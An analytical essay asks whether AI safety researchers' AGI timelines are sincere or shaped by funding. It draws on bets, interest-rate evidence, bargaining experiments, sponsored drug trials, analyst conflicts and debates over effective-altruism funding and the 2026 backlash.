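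No survey of AI safety researchers appears to have measured both their timelines and their saving, borrowing or family plans. One survey of 59 people at an existential-risk summit connected timelines with views on where the field should put its resources, but those views concern what others should do. The nearest evidence on saving is about ordinary workers. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses surveys of US workers from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year, after adjusting for other differences between workers.

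The three researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston might have expected the opposite, since people usually save more when they think they could lose their income. They suggest that the worried workers may already have been short of money. The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so it can't show whether people act on their timelines.

### Bets on doom and on growth

Bets seem to test beliefs about timelines more cleanly than pensions do, but someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if she wins, so the skeptic usually pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects unaligned AI to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't done so by January 1, 2030. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes this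 as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since $100 invested at that rate would double by then anyway.

The bet is therefore weak evidence of Yudkowsky's timeline. If he discounted future money at a 5% real interest rate, he would break even with only a 6% chance of never having to repay. The terms also give him another motive, which is that he wanted Caplan, who has an excellent betting record, to bet on humanity surviving.

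A shorter loan is more demanding. Suppose a skeptic gives a believer $100 now in return for $200 in four years. At 5% interest, $100 now is worth $121.55 by then. If p is the chance that she never has to repay, she breaks even when:

(1 − p) × 200 = 121.55

This gives p = 39%. At 10% interest, she needs only a 27% chance. It might seem that anyone who puts the risk of doom within four years at 60% should take this bet, and that refusing would show she doesn't mean what she says.

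But if she can get a bank loan at 5%, she would owe $121.55 in four years instead of $200. She wouldn't have to repay either loan if the world ended, so the bank loan is better however likely she thinks doom is. She has a financial reason to accept the skeptic's offer only if nobody else will lend to her on better terms.

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accepted bets in which the other side pays up front and he repays double if humanity survives. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who guesses that the yearly risk of human extinction is about one in ten million, gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. In return, Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn put the chance of extinction by then at just under 50%. At 5% interest, the bet favors him if that chance is above about 40%. Critics told him to borrow the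 money instead. He replied that banks had turned him down because his income was small and irregular, and that his main motive was to show he was serious. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, in which Colbourn took $250 from Caplan and will owe $500 if the world is still here at the start of 2030.

Colbourn's bets fit what he says he believes, but they also show why such bets are rare. Before the bet with Grilo, he spent nearly a year offering similar terms for up to $250,000 and found one taker, for about $30. The skeptics who didn't accept had no reason to fear losing to an AI apocalypse. They may not have heard of the offer, or may have doubted that he would pay. A skeptic has good reason to worry about lending to someone who expects to die before the debt is due. But a believer who sets aside enough money to guarantee repayment has nothing extra to spend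 before the end, which defeats the purpose of the bet.

Grilo has also made open offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, and thinks people mostly turn them down because they don't believe AGI is near. That may be true of some, but one person replied that $10,000 was perhaps too small to be worth the trouble and suggested other terms, and the two then disagreed about the interest rate. A sincere believer might also decline a bet that depends on how a forecasting site resolves its question, because she could be right about the date and still lose if the site closed, changed the wording or took years to announce the result.

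Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. Most people couldn't borrow massively, because lenders want proof of income or property. Someone who did, and who gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving to 2030, would by their own estimate also have a 50% chance of going bankrupt, so Caplan's point is stronger against people who say doom is almost certain.

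Bets work better when both sides expect money to matter at the end. In August 2026, Will MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation has risen at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. They break even on average if their chance of winning is 20%. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has a similar bet with Caplan. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has changed the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044.

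These bets are better evidence than loans against doom, because the loser would give up money they could still use. But they test beliefs about growth. Someone might expect AGI in 2030 and still refuse the August bet because she thinks regulation or a shortage of robots would keep growth below 15%. Someone who expects extinction in 2030 would have even less reason to accept, since she would win nothing if the catastrophe came before the boom.

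### The interest-rate test

Financial markets allow a much larger version of the test. Chow and colleagues argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer more to attract their money. A standard equation describes this:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is expected economic growth. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance of dying, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

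Nobody is certain of such growth, so Chow and colleagues built a model with uncertain timelines. They gave transformative AI an 85% chance of producing 30% annual growth and a 15% chance of causing extinction. The model predicts how much higher the 30-year interest rate should be than in a world with no prospect of transformative AI.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted increase in the 30-year rate |
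|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The US 30-year interest rate after inflation was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no rate in their data had ever gone above 5%. They concluded that market rates were evidence against timelines of ten years or less, unless investors were making an enormous mistake. The result hardly depends on whether AI is safe, since raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. They later turned the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

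One reply is that people might save more if they expect rapid growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring things no one can buy yet, as well as more of what people already buy. A LessWrong commenter's example is a treatment for aging that only millionaires can afford at first. Anyone who expects this has a strong reason to save, which would hold interest rates down. Maresca also expects people to want more wealth before transformative AI, but interest rates still rise substantially in that model. Low rates could then still be evidence that investors don't expect AGI soon, even though one household's savings wouldn't be.

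*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond markets reacted to new models from five AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around the releases and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had concluded that transformative AI was closer. The fall suggests that they came to expect slower growth, or thought that extinction and unlimited abundance had both become less likely. The paper can't separate those two extremes, because money is equally useless to investors in either case. Other news could have moved yields, although it would have to explain a large and lasting change around these particular dates.

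All of this tests what investors believe, and safety researchers are a tiny share of investors. If markets don't expect AGI soon, that is some reason to doubt short timelines, but it doesn't suggest that the researchers who hold them are insincere. A researcher who thinks markets are wrong could bet against long-term government bonds, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has written that he did so. If long-term rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of these bonds would lose roughly 60% of its value, and someone betting against it would profit.

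Someone who sincerely believes in short timelines might still not make this trade. Interest rates could fall for years before they rise, forcing her to sell at a loss, or AI could kill everyone before investors notice that anything has changed. Borrowing to donate now avoids the second risk, because the money can be spent before the market reacts. But she still has to repay the loan if AGI arrives twenty years later than she expected.

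## How can a grant or a salary change what an expert believes?

A researcher who bets her savings on an early date for AGI is probably sincere, but whoever pays her may still have influenced what she believes. Money can shape a field's published forecasts through selection, when funders choose people who already hold a view or when such people are more likely to apply. It can also lead to motivated reasoning, when a researcher weighs the evidence in favor of a conclusion she has reason to want, usually without noticing. And it can lead to selective reporting, when she keeps her honest view but publishes only what suits her audience or whoever pays her.

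### One grant program, three explanations

Suppose half the researchers in a field give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other half give it 60%, so the average is 45%. A foundation pays 50 of them to prepare for AGI. Two years later, its grantees' published forecasts average 60%.

If the foundation funded only people who already said 60%, selection explains the whole result. If it chose the 50 grantees by lottery, their estimates would have started at about 45% on average. They might then have raised them by an average of 15 points because arguments for early AGI became easier to accept once their jobs depended on it. Or perhaps none of them changed their minds, and the grantees at 30% published on other subjects.

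All of these explanations would produce the same published average. To tell them apart, we need to know what the grantees thought before they applied and what they would say now in private, ideally with a reward for accuracy.

| Explanation | Average before applying | Private average two years later | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Motivated reasoning | 45% | 60% | 60% |
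| Selective reporting | 45% | 45% | 60% |

A real program would probably show a mixture. If its grantees averaged 50% before applying and now average 54% in private and 60% in print, selection would account for 5 points of the 15-point gap, changed beliefs for 4 and selective reporting for 6.

However, beliefs can change without motivated reasoning. Two years of AI progress might have raised everyone's estimates, which the foundation could check by asking people who lost the lottery. The grantees might also have learned more than the losers in two paid years of study. To rule that out, a second foundation would have to fund another random group whose careers would benefit if AGI were far away. If the grants only helped people learn, both groups' forecasts should move in the same direction, so motivated reasoning would be the likelier cause if they moved apart.

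### Plaintiffs and defendants

Economists and lawyers have run an experiment much like this, about a lawsuit instead of AGI. Babcock and Loewenstein review their work on it in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

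In a version with 160 students, described by the legal journal Judicature (2018), those playing the plaintiff guessed on average that the judge had awarded $38,953, and those playing the defendant guessed $24,426. The actual award was $30,560. The experimenters assigned roles at random, so selection can't explain the gap. Selective reporting is also unlikely, because the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses in several versions, and exaggerating would have reduced a participant's chance of the reward. This is the best evidence that having a stake in a conclusion can change what a person believes.

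A later version of the experiment, described in Autor's MIT lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned their role before reading the case, while others read it and made their guesses before learning their role. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. The researchers had expected this, because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. If the same is true of beliefs about AGI, a salary should have more influence on someone who first studies timelines in a paid job than on someone who formed a view before taking one.

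The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing their role first again made participants less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful. In their data, how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the entire effect on settlement.

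People don't seem to correct this bias when they learn about it. In earlier experiments, participants who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked far better, as Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found with 98 MBA students:

| | Control group | Group that listed its own weaknesses |
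|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

With only 49 pairs, these estimates are rough. The instructions also told the second group that people in their role tend to be overoptimistic, so some may have adjusted their guesses to please the experimenters. But the exercise takes little effort, and a forecaster could do the same by writing down the best reasons to think her date is wrong before she publishes it.

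Students playing a role for course credit might be easier to sway than professionals. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, write that earlier research found self-serving judgments in practicing lawyers too. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found biased judgments of what was fair. Autor points out that these negotiators may have been speaking strategically, so the field study is worse than the experiment at separating motivated reasoning from selective reporting.

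### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has much more data on the effects of funding, but it is harder to interpret. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

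In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

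All three routes could contribute to this difference. Companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. They can also hire researchers who already like the drug, or leave bad results unpublished. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect the outcome, such as by influencing how researchers frame the question, design the trial and analyze the data.

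Cochrane found that the written conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results 17% less often than those of other studies. A company's choice of a promising drug can't explain why researchers would describe a given result too generously. They may have sincerely read too much into a weak result, or they may have known better and written what the sponsor wanted. The comparison can't show which they did, and it is based on only six papers.

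Reviews that pool many trials may have a similar problem. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of industry-supported reviews recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. That difference could have been due to chance, but an earlier comparison by the same team, which closely matched the drugs and diseases, found a statistically significant difference. Matching makes it less likely that the difference arose because the companies had better drugs.

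Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, said it provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. This seems too strong, since nobody assigned sponsors at random, and Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Even so, a careful reader could approve of each study's methods and still get a slanted picture from the whole set, because sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

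### Stock analysts and their banks' clients

Investment banks employ analysts who advise the public on which stocks to buy. The same banks earn fees for taking companies public, and these clients like favorable ratings. An internal Morgan Stanley memo proposed a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" ratings from the bank that had led the share sale with "buy" ratings from other banks. Over the following year, the stocks recommended by their own bank did 5.3% worse than shares in companies of similar size, while those recommended by other banks did 13.1% better. Differences in skill between banks don't explain this, because 12 of the 14 largest banks did better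 when recommending other banks' clients than their own.

The pattern fits selective reporting, but it also fits sincere over-optimism, because a company may choose the bank whose analysts most overestimate its value. Michaely and Womack described their results to 26 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Of these, 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had some reason to prefer the innocent explanation. The poll is fairly weak evidence of what the analysts were thinking, because it measured what people in the industry believed about their colleagues.

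Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, found a better test. Analysts publish both ratings and profit forecasts. Company managers like a "buy" rating but prefer a low profit forecast that the company can beat. Small investors tend to take ratings at face value, while large investors discount them and pay more attention to whether a profit forecast has gone up or down. An analyst who honestly overestimates a company should be too positive in both, but one who wants to please its managers should give a high rating and a low forecast.

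In data from 1994 to 2002, analysts whose banks had done business with the company showed the second pattern, in which those who gave the most favorable ratings made the lowest profit forecasts. Honest optimism can't easily explain this, so the study isolates a strong form of selective reporting, in which some ratings probably contradicted what the analysts believed. Analysts without such ties didn't show the pattern as a group, but 44–76% of them individually showed strong signs of strategic distortion by the study's measures. The test can detect dishonesty but can't rule it out, because an analyst who inflates her ratings a little may still be optimistic enough to score high on both ratings and forecasts.

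Employees who own shares in their company resemble AI company staff more closely than analysts do, but the cause of their optimism is harder to identify. An employee who buys more of the stock with her own money is probably sincere, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain her optimism. But she may have joined the company because she already believed in it, or she may have come to believe in it once her savings depended on it. To tell which, her employer would need to have asked what she thought of the company on her first day and again some years later. Even then, she might have become more optimistic because she learned something true about the company.

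### What carries over to AGI forecasts

The evidence from law and finance gives good reason to think that sincere, intelligent people can misjudge a question when they have a stake in the answer, as the legal studies suggest, and that some experts will also say things they don't believe, as the financial studies suggest. But nobody can use a $14,527 gap between plaintiffs and defendants to calculate how many years a grant might shift someone's AGI timeline. AGI forecasting also differs from a lawsuit or a stock rating in several ways.

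AGI forecasters get feedback much more slowly than stock analysts. An analyst finds out within about a year whether a stock did well, and she rates many stocks. AGI will arrive at most once, and a forecaster who says 2045 may have retired before anyone can show she was wrong. Scoring short-range predictions about benchmarks, as Todd did, helps only a little. Even frequent feedback might not be enough. Babcock and colleagues argue that a disappointed litigant would blame unfair judges for a long time before doubting her own judgment, and a forecaster whose date passes can similarly blame regulation or a chip shortage. Slow feedback therefore makes any bias more likely to last, but we can't infer the direction of the bias from it.

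The payer's interests also differ. A drug company can profit from a favorable trial even if the drug doesn't work well. A foundation that funds AI safety because it expects AGI soon gains much less from a false forecast that agrees with it, since it would then spend its money at the wrong time. Its grantees therefore have less reason to mislead it than an analyst has to flatter a client. But a funder who is convinced AGI will arrive by a certain date may see agreement as a sign of good judgment and choose grantees partly for it. It is more natural to worry about this selection than about outright dishonesty, although a grantee who sees which views win grants might still keep her doubts to herself.

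Safety researchers may also want their forecasts to be wrong. In the experiment, a plaintiff had every reason to hope for a large award, but a researcher who expects AGI to kill her family has a strong personal reason to prefer a late date, even if her salary depends on the problem seeming urgent. She may also want to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues who have heard her defend an early date for years. The experiments suggest that people lean towards the conclusion they want, but it isn't obvious which conclusion this researcher wants.

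### Why a motive doesn't show that a belief is false

Suppose a reader who knows nothing about an expert's funding hears her say that AGI will probably arrive by 2035. How far the reader should move depends on how much likelier the expert is to say this if it is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(she says it, if true) / P(she says it, if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive early, and an expert then predicts that it will. An expert with no stake might make that prediction 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so hearing it would raise the reader's estimate to 63%. If the expert's grant depends on AGI seeming urgent, those figures might be 95% and 80%, and the estimate would rise only to 34%. If she would make the prediction whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 30%. Learning her motive can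 therefore remove the reader's reason to raise the estimate, but the estimate should fall below 30% only if she is more likely to predict early AGI when the prediction is false than when it is true.

In Michaely and Womack's sample, for example, newly listed companies did about 5% a year worse than others of similar size after their first few months, whether or not anyone recommended them. Stocks with a "buy" rating from the bank that took them public did 5.3% worse over a year, so the biased rating gave investors roughly no information and wasn't a reason to sell.

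An expert with a conflict of interest can also have better information. Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, accepted that conflicted analysts had a motive to be positive, but argued that their favorable ratings conveyed true inside information that securities law made too costly to communicate in other ways. Michaely and Womack had tested the idea that a company's own bank knows more about it. If so, the bank's analysts should have picked better stocks, but in their sample they did not. Judging whether the ratings were accurate required checking how the stocks performed, because the analysts' motive alone could not settle it.

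Nobody can yet check AGI forecasts against the outcome, but readers can examine the arguments behind them. An argument that computing power will grow at a certain rate is equally strong whoever pays the person making it. A financial motive still matters because it can affect what that person leaves out, and true arguments can mislead if they all point the same way. A reader who suspects this should look for the best arguments on the other side, though that takes more work than checking who funded the forecast.

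Averaging many forecasts cancels out the bias from people's motives only if those motives differ. In the version with 160 students, the midpoint between the plaintiffs' and defendants' average guesses was about $31,690, only $1,130 above the judge's award, because the two biases nearly canceled out. If every participant had played the plaintiff, the average would have been more than $8,000 too high, however many students took part. A poll of AI safety researchers would have the same problem if their funding pushes most of them in one direction, and critics of that funding disagree about which direction that would be.

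## Does funding reward claims that AGI is near?

In a 2019 essay that called short timelines a scam, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that predictions that AGI is near attract money, which pushes people towards early dates. She also argued that secrecy stops outsiders from checking these predictions, and that critics suffer socially.

### Taylor's case

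Taylor's main example of such funding is the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. It didn't, but Taylor says it got €1.3 billion from the European Union. She reasons that anyone who wants that much money has to claim the project is worth it, and that an AI project is worth more if AI can succeed soon.

This is one project, and Taylor doesn't compare it with others whose founders promised less. Markram was also asking for money to build the thing he predicted, whereas a safety researcher who says AGI is near is predicting what other people will build, so an early date helps her raise money only if it makes her work look urgent.

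Her other historical example fits safety work better. In 1982 Japan started a large government project to create AI. American computer companies formed a research consortium in response, and the US Defense Department began its own program. By 1992 the Japanese project had clearly missed its main goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government support. Their account is secondhand, but it describes people getting money by warning that someone else would soon succeed.

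Taylor describes an unnamed AI organization that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might make AGI arrive sooner. Her colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. One commenter suggested that such a group could still publish its probabilities, say how much of its reasoning was secret and share the rest. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now publish their probability distributions and models, so the charge of secrecy applies much less to them.

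Taylor's first example of a critic is Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher who argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day couldn't produce general intelligence. He recalled that colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me." Her recent example is Gary Marcus, a psychologist who criticized deep learning, the method behind today's models. AI researchers told him to propose an alternative, or to make his case at conferences instead of in magazines.

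The Marcus example is weak. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor quoted criticizing Marcus, replied that he was considerably more skeptical of near-term AGI than Marcus. Another, Yann LeCun, had been telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Taylor answered that a rule against criticizing without offering an alternative favors short timelines, whatever the people enforcing it believe. That may be true, but it falls well short of showing that the field punished people for doubting early dates.

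### Replies, and a later verdict

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could imagine an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards either US political party. If people can find a motive for almost any belief, finding one is weak evidence that the belief is biased overall. Taylor said she couldn't have written an equally good essay about long timelines, and that a bias towards long timelines wouldn't make the bias towards short ones disappear. But the overall effect depends on which bias is larger, and she hadn't measured either. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

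Other commenters described pressure to favor long timelines. Researchers who had lived through "AI winters", when funding dried up after years of big promises, feared another one and thought long timelines sounded more scientific. Long timelines were also the majority view. Even in 2022, the median researcher in a large survey gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A researcher in 2019 might also have attracted funding, with little risk of embarrassment, by saying that AGI was far away but that narrower AI would be very valuable.

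Alexander also objected to the word "scam" because it suggests fraud. Taylor had written that she didn't think most people were consciously lying, and that much of the deception was hidden from the people doing it. She is mostly describing motivated reasoning, which is harder to prove than fraud, though people can allege it much more easily.

About six years later, a commenter who had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact wrote that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction, because AI was badly underrated, as they had said. This weakens Taylor's essay, because she had written that she would have published something quite different, or nothing, if she had found the technical case for near-term AGI convincing. Her suspicion of bias rested partly on her belief that the forecasts were wrong. The boosters may still have been biased. The 20-year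 forecast that her colleague called a lie points to 2039, a year after Ord's median.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, claimed that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of the technology. He called the network behind this distrust the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced models, and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

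Weiss-Blatt put their total spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. The total is plausible, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend that much on AI safety in 2026. But it includes money for studying the risk as well as campaigning about it, so Sacks was misleading when he called all of it "propaganda money".

Sacks had accused donors of paying people to say that AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Its statement gave no date for AGI, and neither side's argument depended on one.

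His evidence that the money had worked was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that the poll is almost no evidence of the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers these billionaires talked about. That was a good reply in 2025, but it has been less convincing since fears of extinction reached a mass audience in September 2026.

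The same month, Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern. Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, defends the movement's underlying goal but admits that its name has "a lot of baggage".

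### Money for present harms

Academics and campaigners on the left have a different complaint about the same donors. They argue that talk of superintelligence diverts money and attention from harm AI is already doing. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores drones hitting passenger jets and pays new graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

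Müller and Spielkamp argue that companies might welcome such spending because worrying about extinction costs them nothing in the near term. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't. Rules against emotionally manipulating users, however, could cost companies money now. Müller and Spielkamp also object to a common calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a vast number of future people, outweighs any present concern.

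If donors reason that way, they can justify funding AI safety even if AGI isn't near. In December 2025, the post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accused the effective altruism movement of believing in imminent AGI on very poor evidence. It cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought current approaches were unlikely to produce AGI. One person replied that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade would be enough to justify the spending. Another person thought the money might do more good if spent on nuclear disarmament, and that some AI safety strategies could make catastrophe more likely.

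The post's claim that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses now looks wrong, since Anthropic's revenue has reached about $65 billion a year. But the 10% reply is useful whether or not the post was right. A researcher who honestly puts the chance at 20% gains nothing by claiming 60% if the donor would have paid at 10%.

It is also unclear whether work on present harms would otherwise get the money. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to GiveWell's recommended charities. Its record suggests it would sooner move its AI safety money to global health or other catastrophic risks than to research on biased algorithms. The argument is stronger for government money and politicians' time, which groups working on present harms have a more realistic chance of getting.

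### The backlash of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on Twitter that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

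Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, people at AI companies do report their views selectively, but they understate their fear in public. This is one former employee's account, and outsiders can't check what people told him.

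People also disagreed about why Coxon's posts spread so far. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks a year of AI breakthroughs and incidents had made the public ready to listen, that fear attracts attention, and that Coxon did not expect the reaction. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls their spread a well-orchestrated campaign by effective altruists. Goertzel, who works on building AGI, says Coxon belonged to this network and feared AGI before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, but he thinks the fear is sincere. If Goertzel's account is right, Coxon is an example of selection, because he held the belief before either company paid him.

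The backlash came from the right and the left. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts. It sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticizing METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

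Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that work for the AI industry. Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. Because he searched for accounts that were pushing these attacks, he can show who was loudest but not what share of all critics have a financial interest. He accepts that safety groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism. Neither industry ties nor safety grants make a person's claims wrong.

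On the left, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is suspicious because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing. She suggests the warnings might be hype to attract investors, but notes that AI stocks fell over the same days. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has spent years presenting its leaders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and that these leaders now seem to believe it themselves.

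Neither Lennard nor Ball shows that people paid less attention to existing harms as a result. Johnston cites polling that suggests AI's importance to the American public rose more in one week than in the previous year. That rise could as easily have helped campaigners against data centers as taken attention away from them.

### Are independent experts as worried?

Alexander returned to the subject in October 2026 with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a reply to the claim that AI companies spread fear to advertise their products, distract from other harms or get rules that shut out smaller competitors. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

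His main evidence for the first point is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

The 2023 survey in the same series gave lower figures for one version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Researchers may have become more worried within a year, or the difference could come from the wording, since the 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways.

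Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in one of these surveys and regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers see such a risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who think AI has great potential may be more likely to respond to such surveys. Grace's team checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

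These faults make the exact percentages unreliable, but they don't suggest that AI companies created the concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports similar evidence from a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

Alexander also cites two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to warn about AI. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton before he resigned, but giving up a job at Google is an unlikely way to promote its products. LeCun, who shared the award with them, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

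For his second point, Alexander notes that Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in tech. By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI and feared an arms race between AI developers. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

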